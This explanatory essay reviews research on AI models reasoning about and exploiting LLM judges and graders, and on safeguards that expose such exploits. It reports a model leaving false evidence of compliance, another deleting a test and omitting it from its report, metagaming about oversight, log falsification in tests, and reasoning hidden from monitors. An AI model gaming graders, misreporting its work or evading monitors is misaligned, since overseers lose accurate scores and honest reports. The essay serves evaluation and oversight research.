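Developers have begun to look for this kind of reasoning, including in models that don't write it down. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two cases from training. In the first, the model broke a rule about which methods it could use, then left false evidence in its work that it had complied. In the second, the model was supposed to fix failing tests without modifying test files. It deleted a test that its fix had broken and didn't mention the deletion in its final report.

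The model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader in either case. Anthropic found signs of one in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. In the first case, the descriptions referred to misleading automated checks. In the second, the descriptions for about 10% of the tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, referred to grading.

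Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare but gives no overall rate, and it didn't test whether these thoughts affected the model's actions. It isn't clear that the grader was an LLM judge in either case. In the second case, the model could read in its instructions that most of the reward came from passing tests, so it didn't have to guess that it was being graded.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a larger study of coding tasks, some of which used model-based graders. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and translated the model's internal activity at each token. Claude sorted the results into nominal awareness (only noting that a grader exists) and exploitative awareness (considering how the grader will interpret an action).

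Most of the awareness was nominal. The exploitative kind appeared almost entirely in tasks Anthropic had classed as likely to reward exploitation of a model-based grader. Both kinds became more common in those tasks during training, though nominal awareness grew more. Anthropic shows the rates in charts. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, puts awareness at about 24% of training episodes in those tasks, with 6% exploitative. Those numbers are second-hand, and the study used a different version of the model than Anthropic released. The translation tool can also invent things, and an LLM judge assigned the labels.

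In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports similar reasoning in its models' written thoughts. It calls this "metagaming," meaning reasoning about scoring and oversight that goes beyond the scenario a task presents. Metagaming became more common as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, even in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

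Further training before release had no consistent effect on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it fell from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a third, where a high score would block the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the second test was thinking less about oversight or only writing about it less.

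In these thoughts, the model often guessed at what was grading it, such as hidden tests or monitors. In one printed example, it considered whether an LLM was rating how believable its answer was.

| Model and setting | How often it reasoned about grading or oversight | Was the grader an LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, training | Rarely, with no overall rate | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 (different version), riskier coding tasks in training | About 24% of episodes, by the second-hand figure | Yes, at least in part |
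| o3 before its final training, three tests | 23.5–62.1% of samples | Often a guess by the model |
| o3 as released, the same tests | 2.7–58.3% of samples | Often a guess by the model |
| ChatGPT, sample of ordinary use | About 0.03% of replies | Not stated |

The rows use different methods and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the models. OpenAI's three tests were also designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, which makes thoughts about oversight more likely. The figure for ordinary use is far lower.

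### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can think about its grader and then ignore the thought. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such beliefs change what a model does. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents about what graders reward. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

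grader gap = rate(grader wants the style, authority doesn't) − rate(authority wants it, grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might otherwise follow the grader's taste to be helpful, assuming that the user shares it.

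Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at several points in a training run of o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed fairly flat and close to zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost.

The effect can also appear without special training documents. In one example, a model late in its training was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. Similarly, an agent in a refinement loop often receives its rubric along with its task.

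### From pleasing text to a chosen strategy

An agent that drifts into an exploit should mostly end up with patterns it already writes fairly often, but one that reasons about its judge could choose a pattern it almost never writes if it expects that pattern to work. In that case, how often the agent wrote the pattern before optimisation would underestimate the risk.

The best causal evidence suggests a smaller change. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of grader awareness in the model from its June study, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for its behaviour also fell, but its solutions to the coding problems stayed largely the same.

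These habits are much more like the persuasive sentences that Hwang and colleagues tested than like orders aimed at a judge. Agents that know they are being graded may therefore drift further towards pleasing text instead of switching to another tactic. It is less clear whether the habits count as exploits, because flagging a judgement call can help a user, and nobody compared the users' view of the work with the grader's.

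Awareness isn't the only cause either. When Anthropic edited training tasks to look more like ordinary use, the habits became less common, but awareness fell only modestly. Awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company, but most of those users presumably weren't giving the model a score after every draft. A refinement loop does, so it may resemble the training tasks more than it resembles ordinary use.

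The two Mythos Preview cases look more like chosen strategies, especially the false sign of compliance, which served no purpose in the task. But they involve code and automated checks, and without a causal test they can't establish that thoughts about the grader led to the deception. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit its grader out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. Conversely, a model that cares only about its grade may behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns a high grade.

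An agent's written reasoning may not show which of these is happening. In Anthropic's June study, a monitor that read only the model's written thoughts flagged far fewer episodes than the internal measurements did. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

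The method of opposite beliefs could be adapted to an essay-revision loop, which none of these studies tested. Two groups of agents would work for the same judge, but one would be told that it prefers long essays and the other that it prefers short ones. The user would ask each group for the opposite of the judge's stated preference. If the agents followed that stated preference before receiving any scores, they would be acting on a belief about their judge. If they moved towards the judge's real preferences only after several scores, drift would be the better explanation. If the two groups' first revisions did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because models sometimes distrust claims in their prompts. Højmark and colleagues put their claims into training documents for this reason.

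## Which changes to the loop prevent or expose an exploit?

A stronger judge can have the same biases as the one it replaces, so developers also need ways to get better verdicts from the judge they have. They can change how it reaches a verdict, repair its rubric, limit what each model in the loop can see, or stop treating its verdict as final. Some of these changes work well against leaked answers but do almost nothing about padding and polish.

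### Making the judge solve the problem first

A reference-free judge can only check whether an answer looks right unless it works out the problem itself, so Zhou describes such a judge as measuring plausibility rather than correctness. The wrong answers that got past the judge after training were unpadded and cleanly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before training.

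The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate answer if unsure. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the sample, even though the candidate stayed in the judge's prompt. Hiding the candidate completely gave similar results on a larger test set, where the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

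Zhou attributes the drop to the judge committing to an answer, but the rule for accepting answers changed too. Under the recompute prompt, the judge could work out a different number and still pass the candidate, which the matching rule made impossible.

If the judge really does reach its answer independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. This gives an upper limit:

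false-positive rate ≤ 1 − a

Here, a is the judge's own accuracy on the problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them, so its rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so either the judge wasn't recomputing the answers or the candidates were influencing its calculations.

Having a judge solve the problem before grading doesn't help if the judge can't solve it. In an experiment without any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. A judge chose one program per problem, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. Zhou measured the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge passed and the share that passed the tests. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 23. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, answering first widened the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of the solutions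 it wrote as judge were wrong.

The main experiment was also unusually favourable to the remedy. Zhou suppressed the writer's reasoning, which kept the writer's accuracy near 20%, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems. A developer with such a judge could use the judge's answers instead. When the writer could reason normally, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

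An essay has no single answer for the judge to commit to, and Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research. Where a correct solution exists, giving it to the judge has a similar effect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this because it bases the grade on correctness rather than plausibility. It also recommends judging every pair of answers in both orders, which guards against position bias but not against anything written in the answers themselves.

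### Writing the reasons before the score

In Wahi's field report, asking the judge to explain its score before giving it worked better than rewriting the rubric, and was a much smaller change. The judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories, and its output format originally put the score first. Models tend to justify a score they have already written. Reversing the order raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9% and cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

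Wahi had already rewritten the instructions over four rounds, adding stricter definitions, limits on the score for code with memory leaks, and extra verification steps. None of these versions beat the original's 46.3% agreement.

The gain is small in absolute terms. Agreement rose from 23 directories to 28, but the original instructions had already reached 25. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match those engineers scored the other 39, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that model. The final prompt had also reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it, far more than on the full set.

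These results also come from code that nobody had revised to raise the judge's score. In the training experiments by Liu and colleagues, agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened under optimisation. Having the judge give its reasons before its verdict takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but nobody has shown that it makes a judge harder to exploit.

Wahi also proposes an untested design that divides the judge's work among four roles, one of which would apply fixed penalties. For example, a confirmed memory leak would limit the robustness score to 2 out of 5, however well the code was presented.

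### Letting the agent repair the rubric

Sometimes the judge applies its rubric faithfully and the rubric is at fault. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tested whether a model can fix such a rubric after exploiting it. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a response under the flawed rubric.
2. It uses the same rubric to explain the response's merits.
3. It rewrites the rubric, with the task, the response and the explanation still in view.
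4. It writes a new response under the new rubric.

The exploit and its justification are meant to show the model where the flaw is. Gallego planted the flaws, which made the exploits easy to count. In one task, the model had to review the photography in the film *Zootopia*. The rubric came with a few lines of code that would give the maximum score to any text containing the word "exorbitant," and the model included the word in its review.

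Across five models with 48 writing tasks each, 59% of the first responses contained the planted word, compared with 3.2% after the models rewrote their rubrics. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric only reduced the average to about 42%. Two coding agents fell for a similar trap in 69% of cases at first and in none after the rewrite, but each agent was tested on only eight tasks.

The models may have removed the flaw simply to keep the planted code private. In the printed example, the code is labeled as internal and not to be released, and the models are then asked to rewrite the rubric for use with other language models. Gallego also doesn't report a test in which models rewrite the rubric without exploiting it first, so it isn't clear that the exploit helps them find the flaw.

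The method also works only if the model can see the flaw. If the prompt promises full marks for one word, the model can read that promise and delete it, but a judge's preference for headings usually isn't written anywhere. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws can be subtler than planted ones.

In a refinement loop, the judge would also have to adopt the new rubric, which would give the agent some control over its own grading. This can go badly wrong. In Wahi's project, for example, the optimiser replaced a rubric with a placeholder. A person would need to compare the old and new rubrics before the judge used the new one.

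### Removing the history and adding judges

A fresh judge at every round can't pick up leniency from a shared conversation. That leniency seems to have caused most of the score inflation in the college essay experiment. A fresh judge also can't see earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether instructions could stop a visible earlier score from affecting a judge. On one summarisation task, a note with a low earlier score cut GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with an instruction to disregard the note, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion before scoring.

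The warning did work when GPT-4.1 sorted messages into categories. Its accuracy was 74.4% both with and without a wrong earlier label. But the warning failed on another task, so it is a poor substitute for removing the history, which Kapetanovic and colleagues call the direct safeguard.

A fresh copy of the judge still has the same fixed preferences, though, and using one doesn't stop a loop from keeping drafts that scored well by chance.

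How useful a second judge outside the loop is for detecting an exploit depends heavily on which judge it is. Training raised the share of wrong answers that Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge accepted from 65% to 91%. On the same model's answers, the share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was not used in training, and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. Someone comparing Qwen with Llama would have seen the scores diverge, but with Gemma they could have mistaken the shared rise for progress.

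Requiring several judges to agree helps less than it seems to. The panel that let through 55% of the wrong answers consisted of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and Llama alone accepted 57%. If the three had made unrelated mistakes, they would have jointly accepted about 47%. Zhou explains the difference with an inequality:

E[q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

Here, s is how plausible a wrong answer looks, and each q is one judge's chance of accepting it. If all three chances rise with s, the judges tend to fail on the same answers. Training against the whole panel made this worse. A 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel accepted 56% of the wrong answers before that training and 85% afterwards.

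### Checks that can overrule a judge

In Wahi's system for improving prompts, one model drafts an edit and another reviews its text, but a program can reject the edit even if the reviewer approves it. The program rejects edits that change too many instructions, add more than one example, tell the agent to read files or run commands, or break the required output format. When an edit passes both checks, the program reruns the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

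Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use tools it shouldn't have, two added too many examples, and one involved leaked answers. The other was the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that a human audit caught it.

None of the 13 was a stylistic exploit. The preamble of favoured contract terms raised the pass rate, so a rule that undoes edits when the pass rate falls would have kept it. The underlying bias is that the judge fails correct explanations that lack a standard phrase, and Wahi lists it as having no mechanical fix. A program could ban a known preamble or limit the number of headings, but only after someone had noticed the problem. Limiting the size of an edit doesn't solve this either, since an exploit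 can fit in one line.

Frozen test cases guard against memorisation. The program sets them aside at the start, and the models that propose edits never see them. If the pass rate rises only on the training cases, the new prompt probably contains answers to those cases instead of general advice. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 frozen ones. Wahi treats this as good evidence of general improvement, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is only two more passes. The frozen cases also can't expose a stylistic exploit if the same judge marks them, because terms the judge favours would raise both pass rates.

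Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from an accident in which one case in a 47-case contract suite wrongly required the agent to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. Agents that had found saved answer files passed all 47 cases, including that one. Without file access, the pass rate was 68.1%. Removing access prevents this kind of leak, but an impossible case also reveals unanticipated ones.

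The impossible case usually misses stylistic exploits, because an agent that adds headings to a contract review still won't flag the full stop. It might catch one only if the judge had started passing almost anything in the right style.

A better test for style is to give the judge wrong answers written in the suspect style and count how many it accepts. Lyu and colleagues similarly measured false-positive rates before training. They ran each judge with the same settings during measurement and training. With different settings, the measured rates might not have applied to the judge used in training.

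| Safeguard | Does it catch leaked or memorised answers? | Does it catch a stylistic exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh judge without the history | No | Removes inflation from a shared conversation, but not fixed preferences |
| Second judge outside the loop | No | Only if the two judges have different biases |
| Frozen test cases | Catches memorisation, but not a leak that includes the frozen answers | Not if the same judge marks them |
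| Mechanical checks | Blocks some routes to the answers | Only patterns that someone has listed |
| Impossible case | Yes, unless the agent fails it on purpose | Rarely |
| Wrong answers in the suspect style | No | Yes, for the styles tested |

### Reporting a score with its errors

A developer who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the reported result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers into its estimate of accuracy. In the simplest version of such a correction:

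estimated accuracy = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p is the share of all answers the judge accepts, FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and TPR is the share of correct answers it accepts. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 71.6% of all answers, including 65.1% of the wrong ones and 96.4% of the correct ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure.

After training, the judge passed 93.8% of answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives an accuracy of about 92%, but the true accuracy was still 20%. The correction failed because training had changed the wrong answers being judged, and the judge accepted far more of the new ones. Anyone using this method in a loop would have to remeasure the error rates as the answers change.

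Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal limit on how far a bias can move the scores. They make changes that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reformatting an answer, and measure how much the scores shift. They then pull all the scores towards a common centre and add random noise. The guarantee is:

Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

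D is a fixed set of answers, D′ is the same set after a random change to one answer, and M produces the adjusted scores. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists of scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the change has at most a 1% chance of moving the list of scores by more than 0.5.

The proof requires the typical shift, Δ, to satisfy τ > Δ√(2/δ), which means a shift below about 0.035 for these values. Much of the reduction needed to meet this requirement can come from compressing the scores. A judge whose scores typically shift by 0.35 would qualify if the method compressed them to a tenth of their range. But compression doesn't change the order of the scores, so apart from the effect of the noise, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft would still keep the same one.

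Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. A high correlation means the adjustment preserved most of the original ranking, including any part that came from bias. The strength of the tested guarantee is also unclear, because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in most places but 0.05 in its list of settings.

The guarantee covers the fixed set of answers, the kinds of change measured, and unknown biases whose effect is no larger than that of those changes. It doesn't cover the new text that an agent writes in every round. Feuer and colleagues also make no claim about accuracy, so a judge could meet the guarantee and still prefer wrong answers. The method is more useful for showing uncertainty in a published ranking than for protecting a loop.

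### Auditing one loop

A developer can check a particular loop without knowing in advance which bias the agent might exploit. The audit compares the judge's scores with independent ratings of the same drafts:

1. Choose a random sample of tasks before looking at any scores, and save the draft from every round, including drafts that the loop rejects.
2. Have fresh copies of the judge score each draft several times without the history. Rescore the unedited originals just as often, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
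3. Remove the round numbers, shuffle the drafts and give them to human raters with the same rubric. No rater should see two versions of the same piece. Raters also need the source material, or they may give credit for invented facts.
4. For code or maths, use hidden tests or known answers that neither the agent nor the judge can see.
5. Plot the score that the loop recorded, the fresh judge's average and the independent score for each round.

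Here is an invented result for an essay loop in which the fresh judge and the human raters both use a ten-point scale:

| Round | Judge's average | Human average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

The first revision seems to help, and the judge overrates it slightly. After the second revision, the judge's scores keep rising while the human scores level off or fall, so the later rounds probably add nothing that readers value. The fresh judge's scores rise too, which suggests that something in the essays is raising them. If the loop's recorded scores were well above the fresh judge's, the likely cause would be the shared history or the selection of lucky scores.

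About 35 essays are enough to estimate the average gap to within half a point, if the gap varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gaps from round 2 onwards would then be clear, but the fall in human scores from 6.6 to 6.2 might be chance. With six versions of each essay and three raters per version, the audit would need 630 ratings. Rating only the original, round 2 and round 5 would halve that.

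A judge may be too generous from the start, so Wahi suggests reporting the judge's score, the independent score, and how much the gap between them has changed since the start, and stating what the independent score measures.

Once the curves separate, the developer can look for the cause by undoing one kind of change at a time. If removing the headings from the round 5 essays lowers the judge's score by a point but doesn't change the human score, the headings probably account for about half of the gap.

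The agent and the optimiser shouldn't see the audit ratings. The developer can also compromise the audit by running ten versions of a loop and choosing the one with the best audit ratings, since that version may have come out ahead through luck or the raters' biases. Checking it fairly would require new tasks and new raters.
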